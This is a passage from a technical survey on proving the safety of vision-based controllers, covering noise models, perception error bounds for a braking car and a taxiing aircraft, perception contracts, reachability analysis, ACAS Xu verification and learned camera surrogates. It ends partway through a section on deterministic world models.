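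Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain intuitively in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that unbounded noise will eventually be large enough to force the system out of a bounded safe set in a single step. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a minimal example. The state is a number x, the safe set is |x| < 1, and the controller can place x anywhere before Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 moves it. The best choice is always zero, but even then the system fails with a probability of about 32% at each step, so only about 2% of runs survive ten steps.

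With less noise, the same effect takes longer to appear. If the safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25, the system fails only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations, which happens with probability p = 0.000063 per step. At 20 steps a second, an hour has 72,000 steps, and (1 − 0.000063)^72,000 is about 0.01. A controller that corrects the state perfectly at every step therefore keeps the system safe for the full hour in only about 1% of runs, and half of all runs fail within about nine minutes.

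If the noise instead always lies between −1 and 1, the same controller is safe forever. Cutting off the Gaussian distribution at these limits removes 0.006% of its probability but changes the chance of permanent safety from 0 to 1. Test data can hardly show which description is correct. If 10,000 values are drawn from the full Gaussian distribution, there is a 53% chance that all of them fall within the limits.

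Unbounded noise rules out permanent safety only if it can push the system out of the safe set. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, write that permanent safety is impossible whenever the noise is unbounded, which is too strong as a general statement. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) mentions an exception, in which unbounded noise has only a bounded effect on the state. The argument can also fail if the safe set is unbounded. A vehicle that drives steadily away from a cliff becomes harder to push over it with every step, so p has no positive lower bound and the vehicle may have a good chance of never falling.

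Perception errors often have a limited effect on the next state. For example, a braking command stays between 0 and 1 however wrong the distance estimate is. Similarly, a single bad image can't push a taxiing aircraft from the centreline off the runway, but several in a row can. If every safe state allows a sequence of N bad readings that leads to failure, and that sequence has probability at least q, the argument applies to blocks of N steps. The probability of surviving k blocks is at most (1 − q)^k, which again tends to zero.

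A single braking run avoids this problem because it ends after at most 238 steps. But the same car will brake many thousands of times, and if every run has at least some fixed, small chance of a crash, the probability of never crashing falls in the same way.

### What an error bound costs a braking car

The braking benchmark shows how a proof uses an error bound. The car travels at no more than 20 m/s and decelerates at 7.93 m/s² under full braking, so it needs at most 20² / (2 × 7.93) = 25.2 m to stop. The controller applies full braking as soon as the estimated distance is B or less and keeps braking until the car has stopped.

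If the estimate is never more than e metres too long, a suitable value of B follows in three steps. At the last reading before braking, the estimate was above B, so the true distance was above B − e. The car travels at most 1 m before the next reading, so braking starts with more than B − e − 1 metres left. This has to be at least 25.2 m, which gives

B = 26.2 + e

For an error of up to 2 m, the car must brake when the estimate reaches 28.2 m. The benchmark's update rule moves the car through each step at the speed it had when the step began, which lengthens the stopping distance to 25.7 m. To prove safety for that model, the braking threshold would have to be another half metre higher.

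The bound makes the car brake earlier than necessary. If the estimate is 2 m too short, braking starts at a true distance of about 30 m and the car stops about 5 m from the obstacle. A larger bound is easier to justify but soon makes the car useless, so the difficulty is justifying one that is small enough. For example, the benchmark covers distances from 0 to 60 m, so an estimate clipped to that range can never be wrong by more than 60 m. Using 60 m as the bound requires no data, but it would give B = 86.2 m, which is longer than any estimate the sensor can produce, so the car would brake all the time.

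Suppose the engineer assumes a bound of 2 m, but the error is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Only overestimates are dangerous, and each reading has a probability of 0.000032 of being more than 2 m too long. The probability that this happens at least once in 238 readings is at most 238 times as large, or about 0.75%, even if the errors depend on each other.

When such an error occurs, the proof no longer applies to that run, because one of its assumptions is false. The car usually stops in time anyway. An overestimate at 50 m or after braking has started changes nothing. Even if an overestimate delays braking, the next reading comes 0.05 s later and will probably trigger the brakes.

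The car brakes too late only if none of the readings it receives while it still has room to stop triggers braking. With the least favourable timing, the last four of these readings are taken at just under 29.2, 28.2, 27.2 and 26.2 m. For all four estimates to stay above 28.2 m, their errors must exceed about −1, 0, 1 and 2 m. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is about 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.023 × 0.000032, or roughly one in three million. This is about 20,000 times smaller than the bound on the probability that the assumption fails at some point in the run.

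Neither figure covers fog that makes the obstacle look 4 m further away in every image. In such fog, braking starts 23.2 to 24.2 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at between 4 and 6 m/s in every run. The standard deviation of 0.5 m describes errors scattered around the true distance, so it can't be used to calculate the probability or size of a shift that was absent when the errors were measured. The 2 m bound does cover any shift that keeps every error within 2 m, because the proof never assumes that the errors differ from one reading to the next.

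### Finite sets of candidate models

The multiple-environment MDP of the previous section fits cases where the modeller can list the possible conditions but doesn't know which one applies. Its models share states and actions but have different transition probabilities. Badings and colleagues note that the idea also goes by other names, including hidden-model MDPs. Adding the index of the true model to the state as a latent variable turns the multiple-environment MDP into an ordinary POMDP. The belief support then shows which models the observations have not yet ruled out. The tiger problem has this form, with one model for each door.

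The models in the list may also differ in which transitions are possible. For example, a pedestrian may step into the road in one model, while nobody can in another. Uncertain MDPs, another common approach, instead give each transition probability as an interval, such as 0.5 to 0.8. Badings and colleagues explain that the usual methods for uncertain MDPs assume the modeller knows which transitions have a probability of zero.

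Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the road is known to be either dry, with a full-braking deceleration of 7.93 m/s², or wet, with 4 m/s². The car needs 25.2 m to stop on the dry road and 50 m on the wet one, so a controller that can't distinguish the two has to brake with at least 50 m left. It can also test the brakes early. One step of full braking reduces the speed by 0.40 m/s on the dry road and 0.20 m/s on the wet one. If the speedometer can resolve the difference, the test eliminates one of the two models, and on a dry road the car can safely wait until much less distance is left before braking to a stop.

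A proof for a list of models covers only the models on the list. This matters little for braking, since a car that can stop at 4 m/s² can also stop at any higher deceleration. But safety at noon and at dusk does not imply safety in the afternoon, when low sun may shine directly into the camera. A bounded interval of sun angles includes all the angles in between, but the verifier then has to enclose every image that the interval allows. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. They see no justification for assigning probabilities without information about which values are more likely, so the controller has to work for the whole interval.

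### Latent variables that stay fixed and those that change

The brake test is useful only if the road stays the same. If wet patches can appear anywhere, a successful test does not show that the next metre is dry, and the car must always leave 50 m. Badings and colleagues call the first assumption stationary, meaning that one true model applies from the start, and the second time-varying, meaning that an adversary may choose a different model at every step.

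In a worst-case proof, letting the variable change at every step is the cautious choice. In one study, Akinwande and colleagues choose the height of the sun once per run when they record images to train their model of the braking camera, but their proof lets it take any value in its range at every step.

When the proof uses probabilities, drawing a new value at every step is no longer a cautious assumption. In the braking example, independent Gaussian errors delayed braking for too long about once in three million runs, because several readings in a row had to be wrong. If the error is instead drawn once from the same distribution and kept for the whole run, a single draw above 2 m can be enough, which happens about once in 32,000 runs. The failure is then about 90 times as likely, even though each reading is as accurate as before.

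The same mistake makes a probabilistic estimator overconfident. If it treats 100 readings as independent, it divides their standard deviation by 10, so an error of 0.5 m appears to shrink to 0.05 m, even if the error is a constant bias that more readings don't reduce. The set-membership update avoids this problem. If every reading in the earlier distance example had the same error, each new interval would coincide with the predicted one, and the set would stay 4 m wide.

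In *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, Jing and Nakahira (2025) assume that the latent variable depends only on the current visible state, so the variable's past values add no information once that state is known. In their driving example, the latent variable is the slipperiness of the road. The assumption suits a road whose condition changes at random from one position to the next. It fails when rain makes the whole road slippery for an entire run, because earlier skids would then help to predict later ones.

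### Certificates that accept unbounded noise

Many engineers object to modeling sensor errors as bounded. Kalman filters, among the most common state estimators, represent errors by Gaussian distributions, which are unbounded. Mestres and colleagues argue that error bounds are rarely known in practice and lead to overly conservative controllers. The alternative is to allow unbounded noise and make a weaker claim, usually that the system stays safe with a stated probability for a limited number of steps.

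Several of these methods use a barrier function h, which is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. For the safe set |x| ≤ 1, a possible choice is h(x) = 1 − x². Without noise, it is enough to show that each step satisfies h(next state) ≥ α h(current state) for some α between 0 and 1, because h then never becomes negative. Mestres and colleagues require this only with a probability of at least 1 − δ from every safe state. The system then stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^H. To keep the total risk below ε, the engineer needs

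δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H)

For a 99% chance of surviving an hour at 20 steps a second, δ must be at most 0.00000014. In the earlier example with perfect correction, a modest improvement in the sensor, which reduces the Gaussian standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.19, raises the chance of surviving the hour from 1% to 99%.

This calculation relies on the exact shape of the Gaussian tail, which is the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate from data. Mestres and colleagues also give conditions that need only the mean or the variance. One of them, applied to h(x) = 1 − x², requires the variance to be no larger than δ, so the standard deviation has to be below 0.00037, about 500 times smaller than under the Gaussian assumption. An engineer who can't justify a bound on the error must either justify a tail shape or use a far more accurate sensor. A later section covers the conditions that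 use samples.

Other methods look at how h changes on average. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, and counts as 10 whenever the true distance is greater. The robot starts 5 m away, and its expected distance falls by at most 0.01 m per step. Ville's inequality, a standard result about random processes, then limits the probability of hitting the wall within K steps to

1 − (5 − 0.01K)/10

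For 100 steps, the limit is 60%. After 500 steps it reaches 100% and tells the engineer nothing.

Cosner and colleagues obtain much better limits in their 2024 paper by using Freedman's inequality, which takes the variance into account. If the actual distance varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 m per step, and never falls more than 1 m below that value, the limit for 100 steps is 1.7%. The second condition again bounds the noise, though only in the harmful direction, and Gaussian noise on the distance would violate it. Much of the method's precision therefore comes from excluding the largest errors.

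Jing and Nakahira design their certificate for latent variables and for noise with unbounded support. It aims to keep the long-term probability of safety at or above 1 − ε over a fixed-length episode. In their simulation, a car has to obey a changing speed limit for 10 steps with a probability of at least 80%. Their controller met this target, but one based on Cosner and colleagues' 2023 method did not, because it relied on misleading recorded data (discussed in a later section). However, the simulated slipperiness has four possible values, and the noise takes whole-number values from −2 to 2. All the randomness has finite support, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about unbounded noise.

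A guarantee can also be weakened by dropping the requirement to stay safe at every step while keeping the unlimited horizon. In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) seek to guarantee that the system eventually stays in a target region with probability 1, though it may leave the region for a while first. They assume that the state can change only by a limited amount per step, and argue that this is realistic because a car can cover only a limited distance in that time. Their certificate is a function V that is nonnegative everywhere, decreases on average wherever it is at or above a level M, and exceeds M by a certain margin everywhere outside the target region.

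A simple system shows that these conditions are not sufficient. Let x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), where w is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x starts between −10 and 10. No step changes x by more than 2. The function V(x) = |x| meets all the conditions for M = 1.2 and the target region |x| < 3.3. From any starting point, a run of 14 steps with w = 1 brings x above 5, and any given 14 steps form such a run with probability 1/16,384. By the survival argument, this keeps happening with probability 1, so the system never settles in the target region.

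The proof sketch bounds the probability that the system leaves the target region on a single excursion from the region's inner part. But the system can start another excursion each time it returns to the inner part, and the number of excursions is unlimited. A valid guarantee would also have to show that the excursions eventually stop or can no longer reach the region's edge, for instance because the noise fades near the centre.

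## Proofs that assume a bound on the perception error

The braking threshold in the previous section came from a short proof that used only a bound on the distance error. The methods below extend this approach to controllers that are too complicated to check by hand. They model the estimated state as ŝ = s + e and prove safety for every error e in a given set. The calculation does not include the camera or the perception network, but the proof covers the vehicle only while every error stays inside the set.

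### Choosing the worst error at every state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes how close to failure a system can come from each state in the worst case. It usually assumes that the controller has access to the true state and picks the best action against a disturbance. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2026) adapts the method to controllers that act on an estimate of the state.

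They take the controller π as fixed and chain it to the observation function o and the estimator q. With a disturbance w, the state then changes at the rate

F(s, e, w) = f(s, π(q(o(s), e)), w)

The only free inputs left are the error and the disturbance, and the method assumes the worst case for both. The method works only because the controller is fixed. If the calculation also had to find the best action, it would compute that action from the true state, which the real controller doesn't have. Lin and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

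Let l(s) be positive for safe states and zero or negative for failures. On the runway, l could be 10 − |p|, where p is the offset from the centreline in metres. The value V(s, t) is the lowest l that the worst errors and disturbances can cause between time t and the horizon T. The software sets V(s, T) = l(s) and works backwards in time by solving

min{ ∂V/∂t + min over e and w of ∇V · F(s, e, w), l(s) − V } = 0

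The gradient ∇V points towards states with a larger safety margin, so the inner minimum selects the error that pushes the system most strongly towards a smaller margin. The starting state is safe if its value is positive.

The taxiing aircraft's heading changes at the rate tan(a p̂ + b θ̂), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44, which is the steering rule from the first section with angles in radians. The tangent increases with its argument here, so the worst error is always the largest one allowed, and only its sign depends on the state. If the aircraft has a positive offset and needs to turn back, the worst estimates make both its offset and its heading look smaller than they are, so it turns too little.

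When the controller is a neural network, nobody can solve the inner minimum exactly. Lin and colleagues instead use a network verifier to bound the controller's output at each state over all permitted errors, and take the worst action within those bounds. The guarantee is still valid but more conservative.

### What the aircraft and a rover can tolerate

Lin and colleagues measured the perception network's errors on a test set of simulated runway images. For each coverage c, they chose limits on the two errors that contain a fraction c of the observed values. For coverages up to 0.9968, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead provably stays on the runway for 20 s. At 0.997, the worst errors within the limits can push it off.

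If the perception errors are constant, the aircraft settles where this controller's steering command is zero. An offset error of e₁ metres and a heading error of e₂ degrees can move that point by e₁ + 0.6e₂ metres. Errors that vary over time can push the aircraft little further than constant ones because the loop barely overshoots, so the aircraft is safe roughly when e₁ + 0.6e₂ is below 10.

This also explains what happened when Lin and colleagues varied the gains a and b. The factor 0.6 comes from the ratio b/a, so a larger heading gain makes the same heading error more harmful. One controller with a larger heading gain drifted off the runway while its estimates showed it aligned with the centreline. Another, with a larger offset gain, over-corrected. With four times the original offset gain, the loop oscillates, and an error that changes sign at the right moments pushes the aircraft about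 1.6 times as far as a constant error of the same size. Some combinations of gains remained safe at a coverage of 0.997, so it is sometimes possible to retune the controller instead of improving the network.

If 0.32% of images produce errors outside the limits, up to 6.4% of 20 s runs, which use 20 images each, contain at least one such error. The proof doesn't cover those runs, so the 0.9968 is not a probability of safety. In the model, the steering also responds continuously, while the benchmark controller from the first section updates the steering once a second. To cover that controller, the error limits would have to include how far the aircraft moves between updates.

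The second case is a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s among obstacles at night. It tracks its position by comparing camera images, and in the dark the error bound grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction and 0.02 radians per second in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can drive in the dark from each state before the growing error could lead it to a state where even perfect perception could not prevent a collision. With a rule that switches on the lights just before that time runs out, the rover stayed safe when it started from points that had led to collisions in the dark.

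They also looked for the unsafe states by running 10,000 simulations from each grid state, with random perception errors within the limits. The simulations missed many states that the calculation had correctly marked as unsafe, because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the dangerous errors push in the same direction for seconds at a time. More runs would hardly have helped, since the estimates had settled after 1,000 runs from each state.

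In a simpler test with one obstacle, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that encloses the reachable set in simple shapes at every step. For a horizon of 2.5 s, their method could not rule out a collision from 9% of the state space, compared with 29% for NNV. NNV's enclosures loosen with each step, as the first section described, whereas Lin and colleagues compute the value function on a fixed grid. The result is a numerical approximation, however, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The aircraft, with three variables, needed about a million points, so a quadrotor with twelve would need about 10²⁴ at the same resolution.

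### Perception contracts

An engineer can also start from the controller, work out which estimates it can tolerate in each state, and then test whether the perception network's estimates stay within that set. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues developed this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), and later papers call the set of tolerated estimates a perception contract.

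A contract M assigns a set of estimates M(s) to each state s. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state its two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave:

- Correctness: from any state in R, acting on any estimate in M(s) leads to another state in R.
- Conformance: for every state in R and every permitted environment, the perception network's estimate lies in M(s).

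Software can prove the first condition because it concerns only the controller and the dynamics, but the second concerns the network and the real images and can usually only be tested.

The braking car shows why the order matters. Suppose it approaches at a steady 20 m/s, estimates its distance from a new image every metre, brakes once an estimate is 28.2 m or less, and needs 25.2 m to stop. At a true distance of 26.2 m or more, any estimate is acceptable because the car can still stop if it waits for the next one. The estimate must be at most 28.2 m only when the true distance is between 25.2 and 26.2 m. Exactly one reading falls in that interval, so the contract restricts the estimate from a single image, while the uniform 2 m bound restricts the error in every image.

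Hsieh and colleagues build the contract from data and optimisation. They divide the states into cells and, in each cell, fit a linear function that predicts the network's average output from the true values, which accounts for systematic bias. Among the estimates that would break the safety requirement, a solver then finds the one closest to the prediction. The contract is a ball around the prediction with a radius slightly smaller than the distance to that estimate. A program checker confirms that the controller's C code and the vehicle model satisfy the requirement for every estimate in the ball.

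They tested this on a simulated electric car that follows a lane using LaneNet, a lane-detection network. The finest division had 160 cells, covering offsets up to 1.2 m and heading errors up to 15 degrees. In several cells, more than 90% of the network's outputs fell inside the contract, but in others hardly any did. The worst cells included those where the car is centred and aligned with the lane. The cause was the safety requirement that the tracking error never increase. When that error is almost zero, nearly any mistake in the estimate increases it, so the permitted radius shrinks to almost nothing. A second case study, of a farm robot driving between rows of corn, showed the same pattern.

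Even 90% is a weak basis for a safety claim. If the errors in successive images were independent, ten images in a row would all satisfy the contract only 35% of the time. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the percentage as a probability of safety, because they sampled states and environments uniformly, and those on a real road are not uniformly distributed. The percentage is more useful for finding where the network or the requirement needs work.

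Other groups have applied contracts to drones, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) presents case studies of vision-based landing. Miao and colleagues use contracts while the vehicle is running. They invert the contract to find all the states that could have produced the current estimate, then give the controller the riskiest one as if it were the true state.

Miao and colleagues simulated 54 combinations of road, weather and controller for a car following another vehicle. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With LaneNet and the object detector YOLO, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state had been outside the computed set. They had learned that set from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, and it contained the true state 91.2% of the time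 on new test data.

The choice of controller also mattered. Nine of the 12 remaining failures involved one of the three steering methods. Another method was safe on every road and in all weather after correction.

The method also needs a ranking of states by risk, in which any action that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. Braking has such a ranking, since an action that is safe at 20 m is also safe at 30 m. Steering generally has no such ranking. Distance from the lane centre, which Miao and colleagues give as an example, ranks the left and right edges equally, although they require opposite turns. If the set of possible states includes both edges, the theorem doesn't apply.

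### A margin in the barrier condition

Barrier functions, which the previous section used with random noise, can also absorb a bounded perception error. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u, with a barrier h that is zero or positive on the safe set. If the controller knew the state, it would be enough to choose u so that

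L_f h(s) + L_g h(s) u ≥ −α(h(s))

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. L_f h is the part due to the system's own motion, and L_g h u is the part due to the control. The function α is increasing and zero at zero, so h may fall quickly far from the boundary but must stop falling when it reaches zero.

The controller can evaluate these terms only at the estimate ŝ. If the estimate is at most ε from the true state, Dean and colleagues require

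L_f h(ŝ) + L_g h(ŝ) u − ε(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(ŝ))

K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the largest rates at which L_f h, α(h) and L_g h can change with the state. The added margin is therefore the most that the error could change the original condition. The margin grows with the size of the control input when the control's effect depends on the state, because a large input based on a wrong state estimate can do more harm.

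For example, suppose a robot's state x is its distance from a wall in metres, u is the speed at which it approaches the wall, h = x, and α(h) = 0.5h. With exact measurements, the rule is u ≤ 0.5x. K₁ and K₃ are zero and K₂ is 0.5, so an error of up to 0.2 m changes the rule to u ≤ 0.5(x̂ − 0.2). The robot behaves as if the wall were 0.2 m closer than estimated, which is the worst case.

If the error is too large, there may be no u that meets the condition. Dean and colleagues show that this can't happen if, at every safe state,

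ε < max{ ‖L_g h‖ / (2K₃), (L_f h + α(h)) / (2(K₁ + K₂)) }

Roughly, either the control must be strong enough to outweigh the uncertainty, or the system must be safe enough without control. The formula sets an accuracy target for the perception network in each state, and Dean and colleagues use it to calculate where they need more training images.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle, the ordinary barrier controller left the safe set and the robust one did not. The same happened when a model trained on 800 images estimated the position and pitch. In that run the robust controller assumed a maximum error of 0.2, but the largest actual error was 0.201, so the theorem didn't strictly apply. They also estimated the constants K by sampling, which can underestimate them.

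The theory assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely, so it covers perception error but not different states that produce the same measurement. Lin and colleagues describe two successors from 2025. One doesn't need a fixed error bound in advance, and the other adjusts its margin during operation to reduce unnecessary caution.

### Aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises turns to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Its advice comes from a large lookup table, which researchers proposed compressing into neural networks. These networks became a standard test for verification software because they take a few numbers as input instead of an image.

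*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, presented a solver that could prove properties of the prototype networks, about ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could handle. Such a property relates a network's inputs to its outputs, for example that the network advises a left turn whenever the intruder is close and on the right. But a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. A network could give defensible advice at every moment and still alternate between left and right, so the turns cancel and the aircraft keeps flying towards the intruder.

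Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer addressed the closed loop in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) and again in a 2021 paper on reachability analysis. Hsieh and colleagues describe this work as developing and verifying a neural network to replace the ACAS Xu tables.

Bak and Tran (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the early prototype in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The results need not conflict, since a closed-loop proof applies only to a particular set of networks and assumptions about the aircraft's motion.

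Bak and Tran made the problem finite by rounding the state. If the software rounds each input to a grid before passing it to the network, every state in a grid cell receives the same advisory, so a single evaluation of the network covers the whole cell. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) used the same idea for input-output properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found it much faster than analysing the networks' internal calculations, though it works only for networks with a handful of inputs.

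The second step, backreachability, works backwards from the collision states to find the states and advisories that could lead to a collision. If none of these is a permitted encounter, the rounded system is safe.

Rounding is a bounded perception error. If the grid spacing for distance is 100 feet, the network acts on a value that is up to 50 feet wrong. A proof for the rounded system therefore applies to an aircraft that rounds its inputs, but not automatically to the original network without rounding, because its advice might change within a grid cell.

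A collision in the rounded system may be caused by the rounding. When their proof failed, Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found encounters that also led to collisions in the original system, without rounding. These counterexamples don't depend on any assumption about sensor error, so a more accurate sensor would not remove them. They apply to a compressed early prototype, not to the lookup table or any version in service.

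### Where the bound comes from

Lin and colleagues take their limits for the aircraft from measured errors, so the limits are only as representative as the test images. A later section describes conformal prediction, which turns such measurements into a bound that holds with a stated probability. Lin and colleagues also argue that assuming a bounded error loses no generality, because an engineer can always make the bound large enough. That is true, but a large enough bound can make the vehicle useless, as the 60 m bound for the braking car showed.

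Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, calculate the bound from the network. They assume each pixel changes by at most δ, compute how much the network's output can change, and use the result in a reachable-set calculation. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even (0) or odd (1), changing each pixel by up to 0.01 could change the output by at most 0.29 on any of 100 images.

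They tested the second half separately, on an electric motor whose speed and current must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Starting from an estimate of 0.45 for both, they could verify one controller for errors up to 0.05 but not for 0.1. The failure at 0.1 is weak evidence about the controller, because the true value could be 0.55, which is unsafe before the controller acts. The comparison of four controllers at an error of 0.05 is more informative, because they could verify only three, although all four are stable.

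The approach also assumes that the network makes no errors on undisturbed images. In practice, the bound must also include the network's errors on those images, and Wang and colleagues call bounding these errors "in general very challenging".

Some perception mistakes don't fit the form ŝ = s + e. In one of the bad-weather scenes that Miao and colleagues simulated, YOLO doesn't detect a nearby vehicle, so there is no distance estimate whose error could be bounded. A proof can cover this case only by treating a missing detection as compatible with a car at any distance, or by assuming that the detector never misses a car within a certain range.

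### Errors chosen by an attacker

A worst-case proof holds for any perception error inside the assumed set, whether the error comes from noise, a dirty lens or a deliberate attack.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study attackers who can replace the true observation with any other within a distance ε of it. The policies under attack are trained to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost of unsafe events below a limit. One attacker tries to raise that cost directly, and the other tries to raise the reward. Raising the reward can make the policy unsafe, because any behaviour that gets more reward than the highest-reward safe policy must break the safety limit. This attack is also harder to notice, because the policy appears to perform unusually well.

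Liu and colleagues prove that the extra cost is limited by ε and by L, which measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation. If the attacker alters a single observation, the expected cost rises by at most

2Lε(p C + γC/(1 − γ))

where C is the largest cost of one step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. Suppose γ = 0.99, C = 1 and Lε = 0.01, so the attacker can shift the action probabilities by at most one percentage point. The bound is then about 2, on a scale where the highest possible total cost is 100. For an attacker who alters every observation, however, their second bound permits an increase of more than 980, so it rules out nothing. It becomes informative only when Lε is below about 0.0025.

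The set also has to describe what the attacker can do. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a specially designed patch on the road could make a car leave its lane. A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof that allows each pixel to change by 0.01 doesn't cover it. A bound on the estimated lane position would cover the patch only if the patch's effect on the estimate stays within the bound.

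Measured error rates can't establish that the perception error stays within the assumed bound. In the taxiing study, 99.68% coverage means that errors outside the limits were rare on ordinary runway images. An attacker who can place marks on the runway would look for images that cause such errors, and could show them to the camera one after another.

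## Proofs that use a model of the camera

The proofs in the previous section replace the camera and the perception network with a set of possible errors. But engineers usually have the perception network, and verification software can compute its response to any set of images that someone can describe. At each step, the verification starts from the set of states the vehicle could be in and must cover every image the camera could produce from them. This requires a function from states to images, and nobody has one for a real camera.

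A perception surrogate g(s, z) is a formula or neural network that replaces the camera and produces an image from the state s and latents z. The latents are a few numbers that change the image without changing the state, as ω does for the real camera. The verifier covers every value of z in a box Z, which is a bounded-support assumption about appearance. The formula in the first section then gives the reachable sets, with g in place of h and Z in place of Ω.

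If g is a neural network, connecting its output to the controller's input forms a single network with inputs s and z. For the taxiing aircraft, this network has four inputs (two state variables and two latents), while the controller alone takes 128 pixels. The verifier can analyze the combined network with the methods for controllers that receive the exact state.

The surrogate must produce images varied enough to include the real ones but be simple enough to bound. The designs below balance these conflicting requirements differently.

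### Generative adversarial networks

Katz and colleagues used a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) to model the taxiing aircraft's camera. Its generator turns a state and random latents into an image, and its discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. The two networks are trained against each other until the discriminator can hardly distinguish real images from generated ones.

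The 10,000 training images came from a 200 m stretch of one simulated runway. The two latent variables were meant to represent the aircraft's position along the runway. The first generator was a convolutional network that most verification tools could not handle, so a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units was trained to imitate it. When the small network was instead trained directly against the discriminator, it seemed to produce only images from the gaps between centreline dashes. A proof based on that generator would provide little information about the controller's behaviour when a dash is in view.

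Katz and colleagues found from their first verification results that the generator often produced unrealistic images when a latent was near −1 or 1. They therefore restricted both latents to between −0.8 and 0.8, after checking that this hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images. The restriction was reasonable, but it shows that the modeller chooses which images the proof covers.

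One proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting offset if its heading error is small enough. The reachable set also shrinks to a region near the centreline that the aircraft never leaves, so the guarantee holds indefinitely. Cai and colleagues later reduced this region from 661 grid cells to 240 by chaining two steps of the control loop before rounding to the grid.

They also applied the approach to emergency braking, with a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. In 3,463 cells, at least one of 5,000 simulations ended in a crash. The verifier proved no cells safe when it rounded after every step, 384 when it chained two steps and 2,669 when it chained three. Chaining three steps left 3,868 cells undecided.

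Rounding the reachable set out to whole cells after every step failed even for a car that was 60 m from the obstacle and almost at rest. The speed in the car's starting cell is at most 0.3 m/s, so the car moves at most 1.5 cm per step. This is enough to touch the next cell, and rounding then adds that cell's full 60 cm and resets the top speed to 0.3 m/s. After enough repetitions, the reachable set extends to the obstacle.

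Cai and colleagues also tried making the controller act less often, so that each run needed fewer roundings. The undecided share fell from 38.7% at 20 Hz to 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz. This made the controller easier to verify, but it crashed slightly more often in simulation.

The braking surrogate has four latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01. Because a cGAN's latents have no known physical meaning, no one can say whether these ranges cover a given condition, such as an overcast afternoon.

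### Geometric image transformations

For some simulated scenes, an exact formula can replace the learned generator. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, divide a scene into parts, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it. Each part has a picture, a mask that marks its pixels, and a rule that moves or rotates both according to the state. With a single part, the value of a pixel is

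pixel = (1 − α) × background + α × part

where α is the share of the pixel that the part covers. Suppose a black pole (0) stands against a white background (1), and its possible angles cover between 20% and 50% of a pixel. The pixel's value then lies between 0.5 and 0.8. With several parts, the formula applies in layers from back to front.

Estornell and colleagues use an existing tool, DeepG, to bound each pixel above and below by linear functions of the part's angle or position. They use linear functions because plain intervals would ignore that the pole enters one pixel as it leaves the next. They then combine the pixel bounds to bound the whole image, and pass the result through the controller and the dynamics.

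They tested the method on three standard simulated tasks: a pole on a cart, a pendulum and a two-link arm. The controllers received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The reachable sets were useful for several steps and then loosened, especially for the arm's second link. At the highest resolution, bounding the images took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum and 26.2 seconds for the arm.

The bounds are guaranteed to contain every image the formula can produce, so this method has no gap between a renderer and a learned copy of it. But the scene must consist of known shapes that move in known ways, which rules out an ordinary street. Estornell and colleagues say that real scenes would need further guarantees. Their definition also allows changes in brightness and contrast, but the researchers model only movement, so each state has exactly one image.

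### Deterministic world models

A world model is a network that learns to predict what an environment looks like. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a world model without latent variables. They argue that with latent variables, the verifier has to consider many images that the camera never produces.

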